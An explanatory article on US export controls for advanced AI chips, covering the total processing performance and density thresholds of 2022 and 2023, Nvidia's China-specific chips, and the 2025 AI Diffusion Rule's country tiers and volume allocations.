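# The AI Diffusion Rule and what followed: compute and model-weight thresholds in US export controls

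## How US export controls reach an AI chip abroad

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation issued in January 2025. It capped how much advanced computing power most countries could buy. It also put export controls on the weights, or learned numbers, of the largest closed AI models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, announced that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule formally repealed it only in November 2026 and set its own computing threshold, this time for chips that customers rent rather than buy. Both rules belong to a series that began in October 2022. The series is based on one body of law and, since 2023, has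 mostly used one unit of measurement.

### Why the controls fall on chips

Developers train a large AI model by splitting the arithmetic across thousands of specialized chips, which exchange results over fast networks. Nvidia's H100, a data center chip from 2022, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the 2025 framework controlled a model's weights, would take one H100 about 3,200 years at that speed, or 20,000 of them about two months. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work at their peak speed.

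Running a finished model also takes chips, since every answer requires computation and a popular model answers millions of people. Researchers also need chips for experiments to find better training methods, according to Egan (2025) in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The government worries about what a rival could do with the resulting models, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists more effective weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation as risks.

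One objection to chip controls is that matching a given model takes less computing power over time. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1's release and used much less computing power than comparable Western models. Egan estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. He replies to the objection that following takes fewer resources than leading, and that each advance at the frontier still takes far more computation than the last. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also said the company's problem was the ban on chip shipments, not money. This is a fair defense of controlling chips, but a weaker defense of any fixed limit on them. At Egan's rate, the computation needed halves three times in two years, so a buyer held to the same number of chips could then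 train a model that would have needed eight times as many at the start.

Chips suit export control because they are physical objects from a narrow, specialized supply chain. People do smuggle them, but each chip still has to be moved to its user. Officials can also count chips. Under regulations in force in August 2026, BIS required license applicants to attach a purchase order for AI chips and generally limited the license to the quantity on the order. Model weights are harder to control because anyone who obtains the file can copy it in seconds while the owner keeps the original. Once a developer publishes the weights, no authority can recall them.

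### From the statute to a license

The legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the president signed on August 13 of that year as part of the annual defense act. Congress wrote that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology, but also that the government should use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the economy. Companies commenting on the first chip rule cited the economic provisions against it.

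BIS exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it usually amends by "interim final rule", a rule that takes effect before the public comments on it. The EAR contain a list of controlled items, each with a code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain such chips. One 3A090 chip is enough to bring a general-purpose computer under 4A090. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS refused a commenter's request to exempt civilian products containing a single controlled chip, because sellers could then avoid the chip control by building the chip into something larger. Entry 4A090 does not cover routers and DNA-sequencing appliances, because BIS does not class them as computers. The 2025 framework gave model weights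 the code 4E091, where E stands for "technology", a group that also includes blueprints and technical know-how.

The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within one foreign country. A data center in Malaysia that sells its servers to another company there may therefore need US government permission, even though the servers stay in the country.

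Whether a movement needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Just before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), advanced chips needed a license for about 40 countries. They also needed one anywhere in the world if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This headquarters test prevents a Chinese company from avoiding the license requirement by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Singapore. The test dates from 2023, but the 2025 framework moved it to a different section of the EAR. When BIS stopped enforcing the framework, exporters asked whether the test still applied. BIS replied that it did, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

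When the rules require a license, an exporter may still be able to ship without applying for one by using a license exception, a standing permission that applies if certain conditions hold. BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, introduced with the 2025 framework, let sellers ship a limited amount of computing power each calendar year directly to a single buyer, but did not authorize in-country transfers.

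If no exception covers the export, the exporter applies for a license, and BIS reviews the application under an announced policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to, while a presumption of denial requires the applicant to show why BIS should grant it. Case-by-case review has no default. These policies can matter as much as the list itself. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Sellers still had to apply for a license, but their chance of getting one changed.

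### Chips made in Taiwan

The EAR also covers some foreign-made goods. Without that coverage, most of these controls would have little effect, because chips like the H100 are designed in the United States but made in Taiwan by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and can go from there to a customer without passing through the United States.

The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip can fall under the EAR in two ways. It may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as chip-design programs. Or it may come from a plant that is itself a product of such technology, or that has a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one such machine is enough. Leading chip factories, including TSMC's, use many American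 tools.

The chip must also match a controlled entry such as 3A090, and its destination must be within the rule's scope. The November 2024 text covered certain groups of countries, plus companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 wherever they operated. It did not cover a TSMC-made chip shipped from Taiwan to a Malaysian-owned firm in Malaysia. The 2025 framework extended the scope worldwide, and the November 2026 rule kept that extension while repealing most of the framework. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) calls this a major development.

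The EAR's worldwide scope gives BIS jurisdiction over the chip in Malaysia, but a separate provision determines whether the seller needs a license. Until November 2026, the Malaysian-owned firm could take delivery without one, but its supplier has needed one since then.

### Total processing performance

Entry 3A090 needs a way to tell an AI chip from an ordinary one. Since 2023 the measure has been total processing performance (TPP):

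**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these computations make up most of the work in a neural network. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it, and data sheet speeds usually include this doubling already. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together.

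If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value calculated for any of them. The calculation must use the chip's speed on "dense" matrices. Some chips can skip zeros in suitably prepared, or "sparse", data, and their makers advertise that higher speed.

The figures for the server version of the H100 come from NVIDIA's data sheet. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page from a German university computing service, confirms that the starred 8-bit and 16-bit speeds assume sparsity and that dense speeds are half as high.

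| Number format | Advertised speed (trillion operations per second) | Dense speed | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 64-bit | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |

The first two results agree because the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by bit length cancels the difference. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting one format over the other. The 64-bit row shows why the rule must use the highest value. The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800. An exporter free to choose the 64-bit figure could have declared the H100 below that threshold, even though its real TPP is more than three times as high.

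TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. It excludes the size and speed of the chip's memory and the rate at which the chip exchanges data with neighboring chips, though both affect how well a cluster trains a model. A related measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's die.

A limit on TPP per chip doesn't restrict the number of chips, but regulators can limit volume by capping aggregate TPP, the total across a shipment, a country's purchases or a data center. The low-performance license exception allowed each buyer 26,900,000 TPP per year. That equals the combined TPP of roughly 1,700 H100s, at about 15,800 each, or about 5,600 chips rated at exactly 4,800. Because TPP measures strong and weak chips on the same scale, large quantities are often expressed as "H100-equivalents".

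### Four things a rule can measure

The performance of a single chip is the easiest to check, because it is the same for every unit of a model and the seller knows it before shipping. But a chip rated at 4,799 falls below a threshold of 4,800, and a buyer who assembles 10,000 of them has the nominal computing power of about 3,000 H100s.

Limits on the volume shipped address that problem. The license exception's limit applied to each buyer, while the 2025 framework's country allocations applied to whole countries. In either case, someone has to keep a running total across many sellers, and a buyer with several company names can try to pass as several buyers.

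Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, so it describes the model rather than the hardware. It is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their actual speed and the length of the training run. The 2025 framework used it to decide which model weights needed a license. Outsiders can only estimate the figure because the developer holds the records.

When customers rent computing capacity, the chips stay where they are. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, describes remote access as the use of chips in another company's data center, typically for rent. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The November 2026 rule instead requires a license for the hardware when a data center provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate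 TPP to or for companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. By the data sheet, it takes 758 H100s to exceed that figure. The unit is the same as for a volume limit, but shipping papers are no longer enough to determine whether the limit has been exceeded. The operator has to know who its customers are, who owns them and how much they use.

### Timeline

Resale and smuggling run alongside all of these rules and have a section of their own.

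- **October 2022:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduces controls on advanced AI chips and on computers that contain them.
- **October 2023:** BIS rewrites the chip thresholds around TPP and performance density.
- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion.
- **May 13, 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the framework, which was to take effect on May 15, as reported in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. In the same month the Trump administration announces AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.
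- **January 15, 2026:** BIS publishes the rule on case-by-case review of certain chip sales to China and Macau.
- **June 2026:** a US order concerns two models from the American AI developer Anthropic.
- **November 19, 2026:** the rule on remote access takes effect and formally repeals the framework. Among the parts it removes, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), are the model-weight entry 4E091 and the low-performance license exception.

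## The chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023

BIS's first version of entry 3A090, which took effect on October 21, 2022, required a license only for chips that met two conditions. A chip's processing performance, calculated as trillions of operations per second times bit length (nearly the same quantity as TPP), had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, totaled across all its connections in both directions and excluding traffic with its working memory.

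The transfer condition makes sense because chips that share a training run must wait for each other's results, so slow connections leave fast chips idle. A chip that computed quickly but transferred data slowly looked poorly suited to a large cluster, and the 2022 rule did not cover it.

The license requirement at first applied only to China, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. BIS added Macau in January 2023.

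Both thresholds were close to the figures for Nvidia's A100, the data center chip that preceded the H100. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% above the performance threshold. Its transfer rate of 600 GB/s equals the other threshold.

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia had to lower only one of the two figures, and it chose the transfer rate. In November 2022 it offered Chinese customers the A800, which AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* described as essentially an A100 with slower connections. The Lenovo Press product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the same 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second as the A100, so the A800's processing performance was still 4,992. Its transfer rate was 400 GB/s. CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of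 Banned-In-China A800* also found that the main difference between a workstation model and the A100 was the transfer rate, at 400 GB/s against 600.

The 2022 rule covered any chip that buyers could program to reach the higher rate, so Nvidia could not sell an A100 with a software limit that the customer might remove. An Nvidia spokesperson told AI Business that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit.

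In 2023 Nvidia released the H800, a version of the H100 for China. Lenovo Press lists the plug-in card at 1,513 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 756.5 trillion on dense matrices. Multiplying the dense figure by the 16-bit length gives 12,104, about two and a half times the performance threshold. Lenovo lists the card's transfer rate as 400 GB/s, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China*, citing a Reuters report, gives 300 GB/s for the H800. Both are below the 600 GB/s threshold. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, were already using the chip, and Nvidia said its 800 series fully complied with the regulations.

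Slower connections reduced chips' usefulness for AI training less than BIS had assumed in the 2022 rule. After studying the controls for a year, BIS (2023) concluded that some chips outside them offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

### Performance density

BIS rewrote entry 3A090 in October 2023, effective November 17. It dropped the transfer rate criterion, so any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license for export to China, however slow its connections. That covered the A800 and the H800.

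A TPP threshold alone would have been easy to avoid by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 15,832 / 4 = 3,958, which is below 4,800, and a buyer could connect the four to get the H100's arithmetic performance. BIS gave this workaround as its reason for adding performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its density is 15,832 / 814 = 19.4. Each of the four smaller chips would have the same density, because its TPP and area would both be a quarter of the H100's.

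The revised entry had an upper band, 3A090.a, and a middle band, 3A090.b:

| Band | TPP | Performance density | Data center chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any | License, presumption of denial |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, presumption of denial |
| Middle | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| Middle | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

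The quarter-size H100 falls in the upper band under the second row. A tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,583 and fall outside both bands, so someone willing to connect ten times as many chips could still avoid the thresholds.

The density threshold of 5.92 also seems to come from the A100. A chip of that density reaches a TPP of 4,800 at 811 mm², close to the A100's die size of 826 mm². In effect, BIS applied roughly the A100's performance per square millimeter as a threshold for chips as small as a third of its size.

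The area in the density formula includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced processes, so designers cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon to a chip. They have to add area made with an expensive process or slow the chip down.

For the middle band, BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which excluded military buyers. The seller needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS before the first shipment to Macau or a Country Group D:5 destination. BIS and other agencies then had 25 calendar days to review the notice. If they objected, the seller could not use the exception. Otherwise, the seller received a confirmation number and could ship.

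The density threshold would also have covered many gaming chips, which can be small and fast. BIS therefore exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers. Those with a TPP of 4,800 or more could go to China through the notification route. This made the rule depend partly on how sellers marketed a chip, which is harder to measure than its die area.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) lists the same density cutoffs for these bands in the January 2025 version of the entry.

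### Why the H20 fell below the line

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, used a die of the same size as the H100's but ran far fewer operations per second. Its widely reported dense speed is 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The 2023 test then works as follows:

1. The TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. This is below 4,800, so the first upper-band condition does not apply.
2. The performance density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9. This is below 5.92, so the second upper-band condition does not apply either.
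3. The first middle-band condition starts at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 is 32 short.
4. The second middle-band condition starts at a TPP of 1,600, which the H20 exceeds, but it also requires a density of at least 3.2.

The H20 therefore needed neither a license nor a notice under 3A090. The results for the three chips compare like this:

| Chip | TPP | Density | Transfer rate (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
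|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, server version | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | License | Upper band |
| H800, plug-in card | 12,104 | 14.9 | 400 | No license | Upper band |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No license | Outside both bands |

The H20 narrowly avoided the middle band. It would have fallen into that band with 1.4% more TPP, or with a die smaller than 740 mm², which would have raised its density above 3.2 at the same TPP. Nvidia therefore had to use nearly as much advanced silicon as in an H100 for a chip with 15% of the H100's TPP. It also gave the H20 the H100's full transfer rate, which was no longer a criterion in the entry.

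A Chinese buyer needs 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on stopping restricted buyers from combining weaker chips but provide no means of doing so. The performance density limit makes combining them expensive, because the buyer needs 6.7 large dies and the memory and servers to go with them. Large companies bought H20s anyway. In November 2024 Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight language model that it had trained on H20s, according to *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of hardware-based export controls.

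*Whack-a-Chip* also puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance. That figure cannot refer to TPP, because the H20's TPP is 15% of the H100's. On some tasks, however, the H20 comes much closer to the H100 than that, or even beats it.

### Memory

The most important thing TPP leaves out is memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To calculate each token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory.

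When a model with 70 billion one-byte weights runs on one chip for one user, the chip must read 70 GB and perform about 140 billion operations (one multiplication and one addition per weight) for each token. The server version of the H100 reads about 3,350 GB/s from memory, so it can produce at most 3,350 / 70 = 48 tokens per second. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but its reported memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, which allows up to 57 tokens per second. At that speed, the H20 performs about 8 trillion operations per second, less than 3% of its maximum.

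This example favors the H20. A company serving many users at once can read the weights once for a whole batch of answers, so arithmetic speed matters again. Arithmetic speed also matters in training and when a model processes a long prompt. Still, chip designers treat bandwidth as a scarce resource. Das Sharma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), engineers at Intel and AMD, write that AI faces a "memory wall" because existing memory inside chip packages cannot supply enough bandwidth for the power it uses. *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024), a survey of hardware for running models, describes a HyperAccel processor designed to use as much of its memory bandwidth as possible, up to 90%. The H20 also has 96 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB in the usual H100, so it can hold a larger model.

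In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. The control did not apply to the H20. Chinese companies that design their own AI chips relied on imported HBM, and BIS wanted to slow them down.

The new paragraph, 3A090.c, applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter. A stack that occupies 100 mm² passes that threshold above 200 GB/s. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded it, while ordinary memory for consumer devices falls far below it. As in 2023, BIS used density rather than a total so that designers could not avoid the control by replacing a few large components with many small ones. Companies had to comply by December 31, 2024. BIS applied a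 presumption of denial to buyers with headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 destination, and a presumption of approval to other companies' operations there.

The paragraph does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor. Such a product has to pass only the TPP and density tests, and the H20 passed both. A Chinese chip designer therefore needed a license to import HBM stacks for its own processor, but a Chinese cloud company could import them inside an H20 without one until April 2025, when the US government required licenses for that chip too. The memory control made sense as a way to hold back China's chip industry, but it left open China's most convenient supply of HBM for running models.

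### More countries, and the headquarters test

The 2022 controls had geographic gaps as well. By October 2023, BIS was citing public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. BIS responded with two changes.

The first extended the license requirement to roughly 40 more countries. BIS drew them from country groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes), leaving out any that also belonged to A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. The additions included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. For most of the added countries, BIS aimed to track where chips went rather than block sales. It reviewed applications under a presumption of approval unless the destination was in D:5 or the buyer was headquartered in D:5 or Macau. Middle-band chips could go to the D:1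 and D:4 countries without a license or a notice to BIS.

The second change was the headquarters test, which depended on where a buyer or its ultimate parent was based. It applied even in allied countries where other buyers needed no license. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from setting up servers abroad to train AI models.

Both changes concern who receives the hardware, so a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that a Malaysian company owned in Malaysia. BIS saw the gap and asked cloud providers how they might identify customers who were developing powerful models, but it did not yet regulate rental. It also asked for comments on how to define a company's headquarters and whether sellers could find out who owns a buyer, which they must know, or have reason to know, for the headquarters test to work.

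### Designing to a published number

*Whack-a-Chip* calls performance thresholds "deeply flawed" because regulators restrict one chip and then have to deal with the next. The sequence from the A800 to the H20 supports this. Each time BIS set a limit, Nvidia built a chip just within it. *Whack-a-Chip* adds that more efficient training software can make up for weaker hardware.

Exporters have to apply the chip thresholds themselves before they ship, and the 2022 version was vague. One commenter told BIS that neither the rule nor the industry had a consistent definition of an "operation", so nobody could be sure how to count a chip's operations per second. Others asked how to add up the transfer rate, or how to rate programmable chips that have no fixed function until someone configures them. Another warned that smaller companies would either break the rule without knowing it or refuse lawful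 sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with the TPP formula.

A chip factory may not know the TPP of a customer's design, so the 2023 rule also gave factories a rougher sign to look for. If a factory receives an order from a listed country, or from a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, it should suspect that it needs a license. Congress had asked for this kind of clarity in the 2018 export control act, which states that effective controls depend on people inside and outside the government understanding which items they cover.

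The exporters have the better argument. Vagueness in 2022 did not stop Nvidia, which had the engineers to work out the rule and the most to gain from doing so. It mainly troubled companies with less at stake and fewer lawyers. A published number also constrains the designer if it measures something buyers need. Nvidia cut the A100's transfer rate by a third and left its arithmetic unchanged to meet the 2022 test, but had to cut the H100's TPP by 85% to meet the 2023 test. The H20 was still useful because the test did not count memory bandwidth, which is a fault in the choice of measure rather than in publishing it.

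BIS can keep some discretion while keeping the threshold precise. It did so for the middle band through the notification route, and it can do so for a single chip through an is-informed letter, which tells one company that named items need a license. In 2023 BIS also asked the industry for a technical alternative, hardware that lets a group of up to 256 AI chips work together at full speed but exchange no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside the group. Such hardware could train small and medium models but not the largest ones.

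BIS's discretion makes the middle band risky for designers, who must commit to a chip long before they know whether BIS will object to the first order. Nvidia could have made the H20 slightly faster and submitted a notice, but it kept the chip 32 points below the notice threshold.

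## The 2025 framework: country tiers and limits on volume

The January 2025 framework kept the 2023 chip thresholds and added limits on how many controlled chips a country could buy. Until then, BIS had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from China and other arms-embargoed countries, because it believed their military and intelligence services could use them. A buyer in Poland or Malaysia could order any number, unless it had a Chinese parent company. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS extended its concern to large quantities in any country. It reasoned that it could influence where developers train the most advanced models by limiting where they can assemble enough chips.

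### A license requirement for every country

The framework required a license to send an upper-band chip, or a computer containing one, to any destination. Middle-band chips still needed a license only for the shorter list of countries already in place. BIS also widened an existing license exception so that exporters could send powerful gaming chips almost anywhere without applying, as long as the chips weren't designed or marketed for data centers. The new requirement therefore applied mainly to data center hardware.

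BIS then waived the license, or announced that it would normally grant one, for most ordinary sales, so the requirement was less drastic than it sounds. BIS preferred this approach to a longer list of controlled countries because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries that were not on the list. A license requirement also lets BIS attach conditions to sales it is willing to approve and learn who owns the chips and where they are.

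The rule's treatment of a sale depended on the chips' destination and where the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered. Suppose three companies want chips for data centers in Frankfurt. A German company could receive them without a license under a new exception for close partners. A Chinese company's subsidiary faced a presumption of denial, as it had since 2023. An Indian company's subsidiary could not use the exception and had to apply for a license, but the rule's provisions for reviewing that application conflicted. One paragraph gave a presumption of approval to any buyer located in a partner country, while the next applied the limits for other countries to any buyer headquartered outside the partner group.

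The German company also had to sign a one-time certification promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the partner group, and not to rent such companies the computing capacity to train a model above the framework's threshold for controlled weights. The seller had to file the certification with BIS only if the buyer's chips added up to 253,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s.

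A separate exception protected the supply chain, because many chips pass through third countries while companies test them or build them into servers. Private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive chips for development, production or storage without a license, but could not use them to train AI models. These shipments did not count toward any country's limit.

### Three tiers

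Commentators soon called the three groups of countries Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3:

| Group | Members | Treatment of data center chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18 partners of the United States | No license for companies based there, after certification |
| Tier 2 | All other countries | Small orders without a license, then a presumption of approval up to a fixed national total |
| Tier 3 | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

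Twelve of the Tier 1 countries were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. In its article *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis counted 23 countries plus Macau in Tier 3. That leaves roughly 150 countries in Tier 2.

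BIS required a Tier 1 country to have government measures to prevent diversion of advanced technology and an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. BIS published no assessment of any country against these two criteria, so a government in Tier 2 could not tell which one it had failed to meet.

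Several placements were hard to explain. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania were missing from the top tier. All four are NATO members and strong supporters of US security policy, especially since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Greece and Portugal were missing too. Israel, India, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same group as Yemen. SemiAnalysis contrasted Singapore, which the United States allows to buy F-35 fighter jets, with Yemen, where forces had attacked American tankers.

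The likely reasons, according to Harithas, are that Switzerland is neutral, India has a tradition of nonalignment, and US officials saw a risk of diversion in parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe. He also suspects that Washington wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement closely resembled its own, a standard that a loyal ally with a small licensing office might not meet. It would be sensible to hold Poland to that standard, but only if BIS had stated it and told Poland what to fix.

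The list also divided the European Union, with 10 member states in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2, although goods normally move between them without customs checks. A German company that bought a server under the exception would have needed US permission to send it on to a Polish company in Warsaw. The European Commission objected that the rule broke up the single market, and *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, makes the same criticism.

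Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND who broadly supported the framework, also thought Tier 1 was too rigid. In the podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), he said the rule should have set conditions for joining the tier. A Tier 2 country could negotiate a larger allocation, but the framework gave it no procedure for moving to Tier 1.

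### Small orders

Most buyers of AI chips want far fewer than a frontier developer does. BIS created the low-performance license exception for these buyers, allowing each up to about 1,700 H100s a year. The name is misleading because the exception applied to the most powerful chips on the market and limited only their quantity.

BIS said the limit was well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 1,700 H100s would take almost five years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training compute at which the framework controlled a model's weights. A company that took its full allowance in each of three years would have about 5,100 H100s and could finish such a run in about 19 months, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

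To stop a buyer from splitting its orders, BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owned the chips and counted deliveries from all sellers together. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the seller had to send BIS that certificate within 30 days of shipping. BIS also required advance notice of larger shipments, starting at 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s. Sales through distributors did not qualify, according to *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice on how to code these shipments in electronic export filings.

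The arrangement depended on the buyer's honesty, because no seller could see what the others had shipped and BIS would learn of a false certificate only by comparing the copies it received.

Small orders did not count toward a country's allocation, which covered only chips that BIS had licensed. Thirty unrelated companies that each used the full small-order allowance could therefore import more chips in one year than the country's allocation permitted in three. The limit itself did not stop those companies from offering their capacity to the same customer.

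The exception made buying chips easier in some countries. Since October 2023, buyers in the Gulf states and parts of Central Asia had needed a license for every upper-band data center chip, even in small orders. Under the framework, a hospital in Riyadh could buy a few servers without applying for a license. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, companies could use the new exceptions as soon as the rule was published and had until May 2025 to comply with the new restrictions.

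### The country allocation

A Tier 2 buyer that wanted more than the small-order limit had to apply for a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for that country reached 790,000,000 TPP, and deny applications after that. The allocation equals about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, which would have cost around $1.25 billion by the CSIS estimate.

The regulation set each country's allocation as a cumulative total for 2025 through 2027, although one sentence in the rule's introduction describes an annual count. A country that used up its allocation in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028, when BIS might set a new one. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and a chip that failed or left the country could be replaced without using more of the allocation.

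BIS processed applications in the order it received them. Each application needed a purchase order or similar contract, so a company could not reserve part of a country's allocation without having chips to buy. Licenses generally expired after a year. BIS also promised to publish how much of its allocation each country had used. Chips for data center operators that BIS had approved in advance had separate limits and did not count against the country's allocation.

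Every Tier 2 country received the same allocation. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could license as many chips as Iceland, with fewer than half a million. This makes no sense as a way of sharing out a useful product. It is easier to understand as a limit on the size of a training cluster, since the number of chips needed to train a model does not depend on the host country's population. However, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the allocation as a supply for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses, whose needs do grow with population.

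A government could double its country's allocation by reaching an agreement with the United States. Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, puts the doubled allocation at 1.58 billion TPP, or roughly 100,000 high-end chips. BIS asked for assurances that the government would protect the chips in line with US security interests. The White House described agreements that also covered export controls and clean energy. A company could start the process by requesting more than the allocation in its license application and naming the foreign officials BIS should contact. The regulations reserved a place to list countries with such agreements, but none were listed when the rule came out.

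The volume figures in the chip rules compare as follows:

| Figure | TPP | H100s | What happened at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-order shipment | 3,200,000 | 202 | Seller had to notify BIS in advance |
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26,900,000 | 1,699 | Buyer needed a license for more |
| Tier 1 buyer's total | 253,000,000 | 15,980 | Seller had to file the buyer's certification |
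| Tier 2 country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,899 | BIS denied further licenses |
| Tier 2 country with an agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 99,798 | BIS denied further licenses |

### What the allocation was worth in newer chips

By 2025 Nvidia was replacing the H100 with faster chips, each of which used up more of the allocation. CSIS converts a rounded 50,000 H100s into 21,987 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,192 of its later GB300s. Starting from the exact allocation gives slightly lower numbers:

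- The B200 performs 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. The allocation buys 790,000,000 / 36,000 = 21,944 of them.
- The CSIS conversion implies a TPP of about 60,000 for the GB300. The allocation buys 790,000,000 / 60,000 = 13,167 of them.

CSIS also assumes that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, which would reduce the allocation to about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. Harithas concludes that the caps would quickly become more restrictive than they looked, but these conversions do not support that, because the allocation was an amount of computing power. If each chip does twice as much work, the buyer needs half as many. The buyer may even gain, because fewer chips need less networking and floor space.

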